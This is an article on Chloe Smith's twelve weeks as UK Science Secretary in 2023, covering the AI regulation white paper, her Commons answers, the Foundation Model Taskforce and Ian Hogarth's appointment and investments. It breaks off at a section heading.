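# Chloe Smith as UK Science Secretary, April to July 2023

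## How Chloe Smith came to run the science department, and what the job was

Chloe Smith is a former Conservative politician who ran the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) from 28 April to 20 July 2023, while its first secretary of state, Michelle Donelan, was on maternity leave. Those twelve weeks were busy for British policy on artificial intelligence. The government was consulting on its plans for regulating AI, it appointed the investor Ian Hogarth to chair a new unit called the Foundation Model Taskforce, and it announced the first global summit on AI safety. Smith's name is on much of this, but it is harder to say how much was her own work, because she had taken over another minister's programme in a department that the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, watched closely.

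A secretary of state is the senior minister in charge of a British government department. She sits in the cabinet, takes the department's main decisions and answers for them in Parliament. Junior ministers each handle part of the department's work, and civil servants give advice and carry out decisions. The monarch appoints the secretary of state on the Prime Minister's advice, and the Prime Minister can dismiss her at any time.

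### The department

Sunak created DSIT on 7 February 2023 from parts of two departments, one for business and energy and the other for digital, culture, media and sport. His policy paper, *Making Government Deliver for the British People* (2023), argued that science and technology had become central to the economy and daily life, and that one department should connect basic research to the companies and products that might come out of it. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, saw the new combination as a clear sign of Sunak's priorities.

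AI was a small part of the original plan. The policy paper set six priorities for DSIT, and the fifth covered AI regulation along with two bills, one on data protection and one on digital markets. The other priorities included public spending on research, scientific links with Europe and the Online Safety Bill, a long-running bill on harmful internet content.

In July 2026 a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved DSIT. According to the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, the business department took on science and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, the culture department took telecoms and online safety, and the Cabinet Office took AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, which had grown out of the Taskforce. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, called the break-up a mistake, partly because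 DSIT could look at AI together with other new technologies and the government's own digital services. The minister for AI now has a seat at the cabinet table, as Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, told an audience at Imperial College London in October.

### The appointment and the 2021 Act

The government announced Smith's appointment on 21 April 2023. Its list of *Ministerial Appointments* (2023) named Donelan as a "Minister on Leave" and Smith as Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, both from the start of Donelan's leave, which began on 28 April. The same arrangement applied to Julia Lopez, a minister of state at DSIT, so two of the department's ministers went on maternity leave at about the same time.

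Both arrangements rested on a law that was then two years old. Ministers had previously taken maternity leave by informal agreement. Smith had done so in 2019, when she spent six months away from the Cabinet Office, according to the University of Portsmouth's *Ministerial maternity leave*. But an Act of 1975 limits the number of paid ministers, and the Institute for Government's *Maternity leave for ministers* explains that the government could not normally pay a replacement if the minister on leave stayed on the payroll. Parliament changed this in March 2021, in time for the birth of the attorney general Suella Braverman's baby.

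The *Ministerial and other Maternity Allowances Act 2021* (2021) works by moving the minister out of her job:

1. The Prime Minister may designate a minister as a Minister on Leave if she is within 12 weeks of the expected week of childbirth, or has given birth in the previous four weeks.
2. She gives up her existing office and immediately takes another one, which exists only for the purpose of the leave.
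3. She receives an allowance equal to six months of her old salary, in monthly instalments. The explanatory notes to the *Ministerial And Other Maternity Allowances Act 2021* add that neither the payment nor the office counts towards the legal limits on ministers.
4. The designation ends after six months, or sooner if she leaves the temporary office.

Her old post is then vacant, and the Prime Minister can fill it in the ordinary way. The Act does not create a lesser office for the person who steps in. It also does not give the minister on leave a right to return, so the Prime Minister decides whether to reappoint her. When Donelan came back, the government's notice *Ministerial Appointment* (2023) recorded a new appointment for her and Smith's departure from government.

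Smith was the Secretary of State, with all the powers of the office, though the press often gave her a lesser title. Times Higher Education used "interim", and Sifted's *Chloe Smith MP on unlocking pension funds for tech investment*, a podcast about start-ups, introduced her as the "acting" secretary of state. The government's own page for the post added "(maternity cover)" to the title. These labels fairly described how long everyone expected her to stay, but they had no legal force.

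Smith chose to use the powers narrowly. In *Chloe Smith*, an Institute for Government interview from the summer of 2023, soon after she left office, she said she had been delivering "Michelle's programme". Sunak had called early enough to give her a week or ten days to prepare, which she thought luxurious by government standards. She and Donelan used the time to work through Donelan's list. Some items were already under way and needed supervision, some were nearly finished and would be Smith's to announce, and a few had yet to begin. For those few, they discussed how much Smith should shape the work herself.

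She then asked officials for a 10-week plan, sent Sunak a note on what he should expect from her, and sent him another at the end listing what the department had done. She also kept Donelan's special advisers, the political staff who work for a minister, and one of them kept Donelan informed throughout. All this is Smith's own account, but this part of the interview is easier to believe because ministers looking back usually want credit for ideas, and she mostly gave it to others.

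### Smith's career before the post

Smith won Norwich North in a 2009 by-election, aged 27, after working as a consultant at Deloitte. Her official biography, *Chloe Smith*, lists junior posts at the Treasury, the Cabinet Office and the Northern Ireland Office, then minister for disabled people, then seven weeks in the cabinet as Work and Pensions Secretary under Liz Truss in autumn 2022. She had studied English and had no technical training. She addressed this in the Institute for Government interview by saying "I'm not a scientist, I am the democrat in the room", meaning that specialists would advise and an accountable politician would decide.

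She had also already said she would leave Parliament at the next election. Williams (2023), in *Chloe Smith to cover Michelle Donelan as science minister*, concluded that she was unlikely to begin any major policy. Smith saw an advantage in having no further career to protect. She recalled half-jokingly telling officials who were stuck on a problem to fire her at it like a rocket, since she did not mind exploding and would be gone in a few weeks.

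### Who else handled AI

When Smith arrived, DSIT was collecting responses to a white paper on AI regulation that it had published on 29 March, under Donelan. A white paper sets out what the government proposes to do, often before it drafts a law.

A foundation model is an AI system trained on a very large amount of data that people can use for many purposes. The June 2023 press release *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* gave as examples the language models behind ChatGPT, Google Bard and Claude. Older systems mostly did one job each, such as filtering spam.

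Frontier AI means the most capable models of the day, so what the term covers changes from year to year. In 2023 the usual example was GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT. At first, governments did not agree on what the term included. Matt Clifford, who helped prepare the summit, called the definition "a contentious issue" when he spoke to MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that November (*Oral evidence*, 2023).

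Two of Smith's junior ministers worked on AI. One, Viscount Camrose, had joined DSIT on 7 March as Minister for AI and Intellectual Property, a role that CITMA's *Peer appointed as IP Minister* (2023) described as newly created. His AI role was more limited than his title suggests. According to IAPP's *The Viscount Camrose*, his task on AI was to help deliver the government's programme in the Lords, and he was also responsible for cyber security, intellectual property and the national mapping agency.

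The other was Paul Scully, an MP and the Minister for Tech and the Digital Economy. UKTN's *Minister for Tech and the Digital Economy Paul Scully sacked* (2023) credits him with work on the AI white paper, the semiconductor strategy and the Online Safety Bill. The duties listed in a later version of *Parliamentary Under Secretary of State (Minister for Tech and the Digital Economy)* include supporting the AI programme in the House of Commons. If both junior ministers had the job of supporting the programme, someone above them presumably led it.

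On paper, Smith was responsible for AI, but the official list of her duties as Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology (maternity cover) doesn't mention it. The list includes overall responsibility for the department, the Online Safety Bill, the research budget, Horizon Europe and the government's stake in the satellite company OneWeb, among other duties. In practice, she answered for AI in the Commons herself, at her first departmental questions on 3 May and her last on 19 July.

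The other centre of AI policy was No 10, the Prime Minister's office. Sunak brought Clifford in from outside government to work on it. Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found technology start-ups, and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of risky research. (Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reports that he gave up that chair in September 2026, after taking a job at the AI company Anthropic.) In 2023 he was the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, which put him outside Smith's chain of command. Hogarth, as chair of the Taskforce, reported to both Sunak and the Technology Secretary.

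Smith welcomed Sunak's involvement. DSIT was new and small, and she said she could call on his influence in Whitehall and with companies. His involvement also makes it hard to tell from her announcements which decisions on AI were hers.

### The rest of the job

Smith had to divide her time between AI and subjects that mattered more to many of the people DSIT dealt with. For universities and scientists, the main one was Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, worth some £90 billion. British researchers had lost full access after Brexit, and talks on joining as an associate member had stalled over trading rules for Northern Ireland. The two sides settled those rules early in 2023 but still had to agree what Britain should pay for joining partway through. Research Professional News' *Chloe Smith urged to finalise membership of R&D scheme* reported calls for her to put Horizon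 membership first in her ten weeks in the job.

On 3 May, Smith told MPs that the government preferred association, on the right terms, and that its fallback was a domestic scheme called Pioneer (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2023). On 19 July she repeated that "association is our preference" and added that there was still no deal (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2023). Janet Daby, a Labour MP, said that Britain had lost the chance to host nearly 400 prestigious European grants because of the delay. Smith blamed two years of EU delay and said the government had covered researchers' losses with more than £1.5 billion.

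Chi Onwurah, Labour's science spokesperson, complained instead that neither the science minister nor the chief scientist was in the negotiations. "It is all about the Prime Minister," she said. Smith told her she was wrong and defended the government's consistency, but did not say who was negotiating. Sunak announced an agreement on 7 September 2023, seven weeks after Smith left, and Britain joined Horizon Europe at the start of 2024.

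On 19 May DSIT published a strategy for semiconductors, the materials and chips on which all computing depends, and promised the British industry up to £1 billion over ten years. Smith lists the strategy's launch among her achievements, though most of the work probably came before her. Semiconductors and AI were among the department's five "critical technologies", and Smith told the Institute for Government that Donelan had done much of the work on four of them. Donelan left the fifth, engineering biology, for Smith to lead. It means redesigning living cells to make things such as fuel or food. Smith made the case for it to fellow ministers by handing round brownies baked with an egg substitute derived from algae. She opened a call for evidence on it on 19 July, the day before she left.

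Smith also had to finish setting up DSIT. She chaired its first board meeting, settled which figures the department would use to judge its progress, and revived the National Space Council, a committee of ministers.

### Timeline

The government promised the Taskforce its first £100 million three days after it announced Smith's appointment and four days before she took office, so the commitment was made under Donelan and Sunak.

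| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2023 | Sunak creates DSIT, with Donelan as secretary of state |
| 29 March | DSIT publishes the AI white paper |
| 21 April | The government announces that Smith will cover Donelan's leave |
| 24 April | The government commits an initial £100 million to the Taskforce |
| 28 April | Smith takes office |
| 19 May | DSIT publishes the semiconductor strategy |
| 7 June | The government announces the AI safety summit |
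| 18 June | The government names Hogarth as chair of the Taskforce |
| 19 July | Smith answers her last questions in the Commons |
| 20 July | Donelan returns and Smith leaves the government |
| 7 September | Sunak announces the Horizon Europe agreement |
| 1–2 November | The summit takes place at Bletchley Park |

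## The AI white paper: Smith's defence and its critics

Donelan had published the white paper a month before Smith took over, and the public could comment on it until 21 June. So for most of her time in office, Smith was inviting views on the policy while defending it to MPs.

### How the scheme would work

In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), DSIT proposed to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. It defined AI loosely, as systems that learn from data and can act without constant human control, and argued that the risk depends on the setting. A chatbot that helps diagnose patients can do much more damage than a similar one that handles customer requests for an online clothes shop.

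Britain already has many regulators. Some look after one sector, such as the Financial Conduct Authority. Others deal with one kind of problem wherever it comes up, such as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. Under the scheme each would keep its existing powers and apply five principles to AI in its own field:

- Safety, security and robustness: a system should work reliably and resist attack, and the people responsible for it should keep checking for risks.
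- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses AI, and to understand its decisions to a degree that fits the risk.
- Fairness: a system should not discriminate unfairly, undermine anyone's legal rights or distort a market.
- Accountability and governance: someone identifiable should answer for the system at each stage, from design to use.
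- Contestability and redress: people should be able to challenge a decision that harms them.

The principles would have no legal force at first. Regulators would decide how much each one mattered in their field and would act mostly by issuing guidance. DSIT ruled out a new AI regulator, saying it would cause confusion and get in the way of existing ones. Instead, a central government team would keep a register of AI risks, look for any that fell between regulators' remits and check whether the arrangement was working. The team would also cover unlikely catastrophes, including existential risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match or outdo people at most work.

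Some regulators had told the government that they lacked the legal basis to take the principles into account. DSIT proposed to address this with the duty to have due regard, which would require a regulator to show that it had considered the principles but still allow it to conclude that its sector needed no action. DSIT expected to introduce the duty after a trial period, "when parliamentary time allows", but reserved the right to drop it if regulators managed without it.

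### A hiring tool under the scheme

One of DSIT's own examples was a fictional recruitment company whose AI system draws up shortlists from application forms. The danger is that the system learns from past hiring decisions and goes on rejecting the kinds of people whom employers used to reject. The scheme would deal with it roughly like this:

1. The Equality and Human Rights Commission and the ICO write joint guidance, together with the inspectorate that polices employment agencies.
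2. The guidance covers what the company should disclose, how it should vet its suppliers, how it should test for bias and how applicants can challenge a result.
3. The company follows the guidance, perhaps with the help of published technical standards.
4. If the tool discriminates anyway, a rejected applicant relies on the law as it stood before, mainly the Equality Act 2010 and data protection law. DSIT stated that the principles would create no new rights and no new routes to redress.

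This works fairly well when the same company builds and uses the tool. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its reply to the consultation, describes a harder case. An accountancy firm buys a shortlisting tool from a British supplier. The supplier built it on a foundation model from a company abroad, which had trained the model on biased records of past hiring. A rejected applicant brings a discrimination claim. The law commonly holds the accountancy firm liable and occasionally the supplier, but the model's developer is very hard to hold liable. The firm that pays is therefore the one least able to find or correct the fault, and the developer has little legal reason to correct it, although it could.

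DSIT had seen part of this problem in March 2023, when it admitted in the white paper that large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit. DSIT still thought it "premature" to take specific action on them, but it raised the idea of requiring developers to report any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.

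### Smith's three sessions in the Commons

Smith first answered questions on 3 May, five days into the job. According to the House of Commons transcript, *Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2023), the Labour MP Darren Jones asked how her department would protect elections from fake videos, images and audio. She replied that electoral law already covered offences such as false statements, that regulators in different sectors would apply guidance on AI, and that a central team would look out for risks. She did not say which regulator would deal with a faked recording of a candidate, and it is hard to tell from the white paper.

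Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked whether Britain should take the initiative on international standards for AI. Smith said it should, so that "any regulation of AI that may be needed" would reflect British values. Her wording left open whether regulation was needed.

Her second session, on 14 June, was harder. Sunak had announced the AI safety summit a week earlier and had given a speech about making AI safe on 12 June. Alan Brown of the Scottish National Party (SNP) described how Snapchat's chatbot had encouraged a journalist posing as a 13-year-old girl to meet a 35-year-old man. Smith said that the Online Safety Bill would cover AI. Jeremy Wright, a Conservative and former culture secretary, then argued that the bill showed why the government should regulate quickly rather than wait for the technology to develop and then try to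 fit rules to it.

Smith came closest to making an argument of her own in her reply to Wright. Parallel Parliament's transcript has her asking MPs to notice "the distinction between regulation and legislation". She argued that regulators could start work on AI straight away with their existing powers, without waiting for a new Act.

Smith's defence has some merit. The Online Safety Bill had taken years, and an AI bill drafted in the spring of 2023 might well have targeted the wrong things. But regulators get their powers from legislation, so the distinction helps only where a regulator already has the power it needs, as the ICO does over an employer that misuses applicants' data. Several regulators had already told DSIT that they were worried about cases where no regulator had the power to act.

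Labour criticised the paper itself. Alex Davies-Jones, a shadow minister, called it "already out of date" and asked what Smith was doing to train workers. Smith replied that she had seen no substance in Labour's approach, and mentioned £30 million for courses to bring people from disadvantaged backgrounds into AI. Lucy Powell, who shadowed Smith's post, asked whether she agreed with the Prime Minister that the white paper was "now defunct". Smith answered that Britain would lead at home, overseas and in its public services, as Sunak had set out that week, but she did not accept or rebut the description.

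In her last session, on 19 July, Smith told MPs the government would return with proposals in the autumn. Davies-Jones asked about criminals who use voice-cloning software, which could cost as little as 76p a month, to trick victims out of money over the phone. Smith cited the regulators, the Online Safety Bill and existing criminal law, and said her officials were helping Ofcom, the communications regulator, prepare for its new duties.

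Voice-cloning fraud is a useful test of the scheme because it is plainly illegal already. The police can act against the criminal, whatever tool he uses, if they can find him. But the Online Safety Bill was mainly about online services, and these victims were reached by phone. The white paper offered principles that a regulator might apply to the company selling the cloning software, but Smith did not say which regulator would do so.

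Clark had asked the most awkward question of the three sessions a little earlier that morning. He accepted the government's promise of a duty and asked when it would keep it. He wanted to know whether the duty would be in that autumn's King's Speech, which would list the government's bills for the next session and would be the last opportunity until 2025. Smith confirmed that the plan was in the white paper but said, according to Parallel Parliament, that she could not commit to the contents of the speech, which left the duty without a date. Ministers normally refuse to make such commitments, and she was leaving the next day, so her refusal is weak evidence of her own view.

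### Copyright

Musicians, writers and publishers wanted to know whether AI companies could train models on their work without permission or payment. MPs raised the issue with Smith twice. On 3 May, Labour's Kevin Brennan asked how the government would protect creative content. Smith told him that she was meeting the industry that afternoon and that copyright would be "a focus as we take this work forward". On 14 June, the Liberal Democrat Sarah Olney asked whether Smith believed that training on copyrighted work without a licence infringed UK law. Smith did not answer the legal question, but said that her department was working closely with the culture department, which would publish something shortly, and that intellectual property was at the heart of the government's approach.

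The white paper could not have helped her, because DSIT had put the balance between the rights of creators and those of AI developers outside its scope and left it to separate work. The Intellectual Property Office brought the two sides together to write a voluntary code, but in February 2024 the government admitted that they could not agree on one. Ministers said they would take over the talks and look at ways to make developers more open about their training data.

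### The Downing Street roundtable

On 2 June the government published an account of a meeting that Smith had hosted at Downing Street. According to the press release, the UK government's *Technology Secretary holds roundtable with leading AI innovators*, the discussion had three themes:

- the risks and opportunities of AI, and the guardrails it needed
- where the UK should play a larger part, including in global regulation
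- what the government could do, other than regulate, to help AI companies grow

The group discussed wider access to open datasets and more capital for small companies. Smith told them that there was little time to act, but that regulation had to manage the risks without holding back growth.

The published list has 20 names. Three were from government: Smith, Viscount Camrose and the chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean. Matt Clifford came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The other 16 came from companies, including the image-generator company Stability AI, the chip designer Graphcore, the self-driving car company Wayve and the data company Palantir. The list includes no charity, trade union, consumer group, university or regulator. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are not on it either, but their chief executives had met Sunak on 24 May.

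Officials spoke to 364 people during the consultation, through workshops, roundtables and individual meetings, and anyone could reply in writing, so it would be unfair to judge the whole consultation by one guest list. But this was the meeting Smith chose to publicise while the consultation was open, and nobody on the list was there to speak for people affected by AI decisions.

### Was the paper out of date?

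Labour's charge had a basis in the government's own behaviour. Hayward (2023), in *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?*, described how the government called for light regulation in its March white paper and then, following alarm about ChatGPT and apocalyptic warnings from some scientists, briefed that it would toughen its approach. Stacey and O'Carroll (2023), in the Guardian article *Sunak and Starmer race to update AI policy as technology surges ahead*, reported that the Labour leader, Keir Starmer, was rethinking his position at the same time. If Sunak now believed that the most capable models might need new controls, the white paper, which called such controls premature, no longer described his policy.

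Paul Scully, one of Smith's junior ministers, gave the government's fullest answer in a debate on 29 June. He argued that the white paper had stayed up to date because it was flexible (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He said that DSIT had designed it to handle unforeseen risks and that industry had praised it for this.

This is a fair answer to the complaint that a new product has appeared since March, because regulators can apply the same five principles to it. It is weaker on foundation models, because no regulator was clearly responsible for them. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, made a better defence in published evidence to a parliamentary committee. He thought the white paper's reasoning still held for large language models, since existing law already applied to AI and some regulators, such as the ICO and the competition authority,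 work across every sector. That fills part of the gap, but those two bodies deal with personal data, competition and consumer protection, so a model that helped someone design a weapon would probably fall outside both their remits.

### Was it too weak?

Sanchez-Graells (2023), a professor of economic law at Bristol, criticised the white paper on different grounds in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*. He was responding to reports that Sunak would pitch Britain to President Biden as the natural home of global AI rules. He thought the pitch had little substance. The white paper was lax and short on detail, and even the ICO had criticised it. He argued that other countries did not need a British version, because the European Union was close to passing its AI Act, a binding law, and Japan had adopted a principles-based approach in 2019. He also argued that the government was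 neglecting harms that were already happening, such as discrimination by algorithms, and that its data protection bill threatened to weaken people's rights. He wanted ministers to revise both the white paper and the bill before offering to lead other countries on AI regulation.

His argument about credibility is strong and does not depend on any view of future AI. His claim that experts were united in putting the risk of human extinction close to zero is much weaker, because many prominent AI researchers had just signed a public statement that treated the risk as a global priority. He also saw no breakthrough that called for new regulation, so he disagreed with the critics who thought advances in AI had already made the paper out of date.

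Brown raised the European comparison with Smith on 19 July and asked her to commit to an AI law. She told him he was "telling the wrong story" and said that the framework covered the whole UK, that the summit would lead internationally, and that business had welcomed the approach. The last point, which she made often, was true but weak, since companies can be expected to like a scheme that puts no new legal obligations on them.

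In its reply to the consultation, Carnegie UK, a charitable foundation that had developed proposals for regulating online harms, strongly advised against DSIT's plan to build up evidence first and adapt the rules as it learned. Online services change almost continuously, it argued, and new ones can spread before anyone has finished a proper long-term study of the old ones. A government that waits for good evidence may therefore wait indefinitely. The government replied in February 2024 that a hasty law could miss the real risks, go out of date quickly and stifle innovation. Both dangers are real, and the choice depends on whether a bad law is harder to repair than the damage done while there is no law. Neither side showed which is harder.

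### The response of February 2024

DSIT had promised a response within six months of publication, by the end of September 2023. In July, Smith promised it for the autumn. Donelan presented it on 6 February 2024, more than six months after Smith had left.

The government had received 409 written replies. More than half of respondents thought the principles would cover the main risks if regulators applied them effectively, and nearly all supported central monitoring. Most said people harmed by AI had inadequate ways to seek redress. Most also agreed the duty to have due regard would strengthen regulators' mandates, although nearly a quarter warned that regulators would need more money and skills to carry it out. About a third wanted further, targeted legal measures.

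A majority agreed that making organisations disclose their use of AI would "improve" transparency. Some respondents may have answered a stricter question, however, because an annex to the white paper asked whether disclosure would "adequately ensure" transparency. DSIT corrected the wording only on 4 July, two weeks after the consultation closed.

The government welcomed the support for the duty but put off the decision. It thought a voluntary approach offered "critical adaptability" for now, and it would first review regulators' progress. It asked some of them to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024 and gave regulators £10 million to build their expertise.

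The larger change concerned what the UK government now called highly capable general-purpose AI, meaning foundation models that can do many different tasks at least as well as the most advanced models of the day. In March 2023 it had called specific action on foundation models premature. It now accepted that regulating AI according to how it is used might miss significant risks from the most capable models and leave their developers unaccountable. It made a case for binding rules on the few companies developing these models. The computing power used in training and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities would together decide which models the rules covered. Developers might then have to disclose information about their training data, follow set procedures for managing risks or meet standards of corporate governance.

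None of this was law, and the government would legislate only if it concluded that companies could not all be relied on to keep their voluntary commitments, that existing legal powers were not enough, and that new rules would reduce the risk considerably without unduly dampening innovation and competition. In a statement to Parliament the same day, Donelan (2024) said that AI would ultimately require legislation but that acting too soon could stifle innovation. She listed Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters of the approach, along with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The last two are research groups that work on the most serious risks from AI, and their support is harder to attribute to commercial interest.

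Sanchez-Graells, in *High hopes but little movement for public sector AI use regulation*, found very little change from the original proposals and a good deal of self-congratulation. He was right about hiring, lending and most other everyday uses. The government had substantially changed its reasoning about the most capable models, though it had not yet changed anyone's obligations. PoliticsHome's *UK Could End Up "Powerless" To Prevent AI Risks* quoted technology figures who wanted legislation urgently.

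### Labour and the missing bill

Clark's warning about parliamentary time proved correct. The Conservatives lost the July 2024 general election without having introduced the duty. Labour, which had called the white paper out of date, took office, and Starmer was expected to announce an AI bill in the King's Speech that month. Nover reported in *From Sunak to Starmer* that the government pulled the bill at the last minute and gave no reason.

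Starmer focused on measures that needed no new law. According to The Spectator's *Is Keir Starmer prepared for the AI-pocalypse?* (2026), he poured resources into the AI Security Institute, and in January 2025 he published an action plan for spreading AI through the economy. Parliament had passed neither the duty nor a general AI law by the end of 2025. It probably still has not as of December 2026, though this is an inference from the position a year earlier.

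## The Foundation Model Taskforce: from the April funding to Ian Hogarth's appointment

Smith inherited the Taskforce, as she had the white paper. The government first named it in March 2023 in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of its foreign and defence strategy. Sunak and Donelan announced its initial £100 million on 24 April, and it still had no chair when Smith arrived four days later. By the time she left, Hogarth was running it and hiring researchers, and the government was describing its job quite differently.

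### A vaccine taskforce for AI

The government modelled the AI taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. Under its chair, the venture capitalist Kate Bingham, the Vaccine Taskforce ordered several vaccines before anyone knew which would work. The AI taskforce would also have an outside expert in charge, reporting directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. It would have "delegated authority", which generally means the power to take certain decisions, such as whom to hire or what to buy, without asking ministers each time. The government did not announce how much the chair could spend on his own authority.

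The comparison with the Vaccine Taskforce was imperfect, because the AI Taskforce had several jobs and it was much less clear what would count as success. Bingham's unit had only to obtain vaccines, and everyone could see whether they had arrived.

Formally, Smith had the same standing over the Taskforce as Sunak, but Hogarth's account suggests that Sunak mattered more. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the transcript of a House of Lords hearing that September, Hogarth said he was delivering the Prime Minister's mandate. He recalled Sunak telling him to report to both Sunak and the Secretary of State, and to build a research team quickly. Hogarth had little reason to dwell on Smith's part, since she had been his minister for only about a month and Donelan had returned by the time of the hearing.

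### What the £100 million was for

In April the government presented the Taskforce mainly as an economic project. Its press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, said the money would be spent on "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement". The government wanted "sovereign" capabilities, which usually means technology that a country can build or control itself. It expected the first pilots in public services within six months. It also wanted the Taskforce to help direct some £900 million already set aside for a supercomputer and other computing for AI research. It cited research suggesting that wide use of foundation models could triple national productivity growth.

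The June announcement of Hogarth's appointment had a different balance:

| | 24 April 2023 | 18 June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Build British capability in foundation models and spread their use | Lead research on AI safety, as part of developing foundation models |
| Use of the £100 million | Infrastructure, and buying AI for public services | Setting up the Taskforce, to seize opportunities and improve safety |
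| Public services | First pilots within six months | A general hope of better services, with no pilots |
| Why safety matters | People will adopt AI only if they trust it | AI carries risks that need research and international guardrails |
| Next milestone | The pilots | Safety research before the summit |

Donelan had already said in April that the greatest capability Britain could develop was in the safety and reliability of these systems, and that the Taskforce would prioritise "exactly that". But her reason was that the public and businesses would then have the confidence to use AI. The June announcement still included the aims of building British capabilities and public confidence, so the government could fairly say it had dropped none of its broad aims.

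In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) went further than either press release. He said on 12 June that, with the Taskforce's £100 million, Britain was putting more money into AI safety than any other government. He counted the whole sum as safety funding, though his government had promised it for infrastructure and procurement seven weeks earlier. He listed AI in public services separately, as another part of his strategy. Hogarth also counted the whole sum as safety funding when he wrote on Twitter that he had "£100m to spend on AI safety".

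The Taskforce's purpose changed, although the wording makes it look like only a shift of emphasis. Buying AI tools for schools and hospitals takes different people from testing whether a company's model could help with a cyberattack, and money the Taskforce spent on one was not available for the other.

Smith's statement in June was closer to the April announcement than to Sunak's and Hogarth's statements in the same press release. She said the Taskforce would steer "responsible and ethical development" and keep Britain at the forefront of using AI to "deliver growth and future-proof our economy". Donelan had used almost the same phrase about the economy in April. Smith mentioned trustworthy tools but not safety research or the summit, while Sunak and Hogarth both spoke of safety. Press officers usually draft such statements, so hers is weak evidence of what she thought. It does suggest that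 her department was still presenting the Taskforce as a way to increase growth after No 10 had begun presenting it as a safety body.

Smith herself announced a separate, smaller sum for AI that month. Computer Weekly's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI Foundation Model Taskforce* reports that she launched a £54 million package for AI projects at London Tech Week. Of this, £31 million was for work based at the University of Southampton on developing AI responsibly, involving businesses and the public as well as academics.

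### Why Hogarth was a surprising choice

Hogarth had founded the concert-listing start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural. He was a visiting professor at University College London and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. His background was conventional for the job the government had described in April.

Hogarth's views were less conventional. In April 2023, the same month as the funding announcement, the Financial Times published his essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". He used "God-like AI" to mean a system that could learn and develop by itself and transform the world around it, and argued that a few companies were racing to build one without enough oversight. Two months later the government put him in charge of a unit it had launched to accelerate British AI. His appointment is probably better evidence of Sunak's change of mind than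 the wording of either press release.

Hogarth used the announcement to recruit, asking AI specialists and safety researchers around the world to get in touch. He told the Lords that when he arrived, DSIT had only one researcher with a background in machine learning, the technique behind modern AI, who had dropped out of a PhD to become the Secretary of State's special adviser. Hogarth called this a testament to "her vision for the department". He did not name the minister, but Smith had kept Donelan's advisers, so the credit presumably belongs to Donelan.

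People who feared extreme risks from AI had reason to welcome a chair who took those risks seriously. The main objection was to the Taskforce's priorities rather than to Hogarth. At the same Lords hearing, Ben Brooks of Stability AI argued that a focus on ever larger models overlooked the small firms and independent developers who adapt open models, which anyone can download. He thought Britain's advantage lay in helping them. Stability AI released open models and stood to gain from such a policy, but Brooks was right that the Taskforce's new work offered these firms little.

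In early 2024 the Lords committee made a similar complaint, warning that Britain's narrow focus on AI safety could leave the country behind, Tech Monitor reported. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the committee thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and wanted ministers to explore a sovereign British language model. The government had promised something close to that in April 2023. A government witness had already conceded, in a transcript published by UK Parliament, that the Taskforce and the summit had led the government to focus much of what it said about AI on safety. He wished it could talk about innovation with "equal emphasis". The committee still called for mandatory safety tests on high-risk models, which Hogarth had no power to impose.

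### His investments

Hogarth had a financial interest in some of the companies whose products he would examine. Tech Monitor reported that, by his own count, he had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups. When the government appointed him, it said only that he had agreed to measures such as selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* later named the four companies that fell directly within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Stability AI, the AI safety start-up Conjecture, and Lakera, which makes security tools for AI. The terms were as follows:

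- He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although the department considered it outside the Taskforce's scope.
- He arranged to receive no personal gain from his shares in Stability AI.
- The price of the shares he sold was their value in June 2023, when he became chair, whatever they were worth on the day of the sale.
- He would take no part in purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest.
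- He would not pass on confidential information from the job to his outside interests.

The rule on prices matters most because, without it, Hogarth could have held his shares for some months while the Taskforce's work, or general excitement about AI, raised their value. Anthropic's value has since risen many times over, so a late sale at the market price could have made him a great deal of money.

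The rule on information is harder to enforce. Hogarth stayed at Plural as a general partner, one of the people who run the fund. He agreed to keep out of its decisions on companies directly within the Taskforce's scope, but someone who has learned which models are dangerous, or which kinds of safety tool work, can't easily forget it when considering other investments. The government accepted this drawback in order to hire someone from the industry. Hogarth made the agreement with the department's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, and there is no sign that Smith negotiated any of it.

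Clifford, who had advised Sunak and the Technology Secretary on developing the Taskforce while the government looked for a chair, later raised a similar problem when he moved to Anthropic. At first he meant to stay on at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency while working there. Onwurah, by then chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to ministers (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

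### The promise of access

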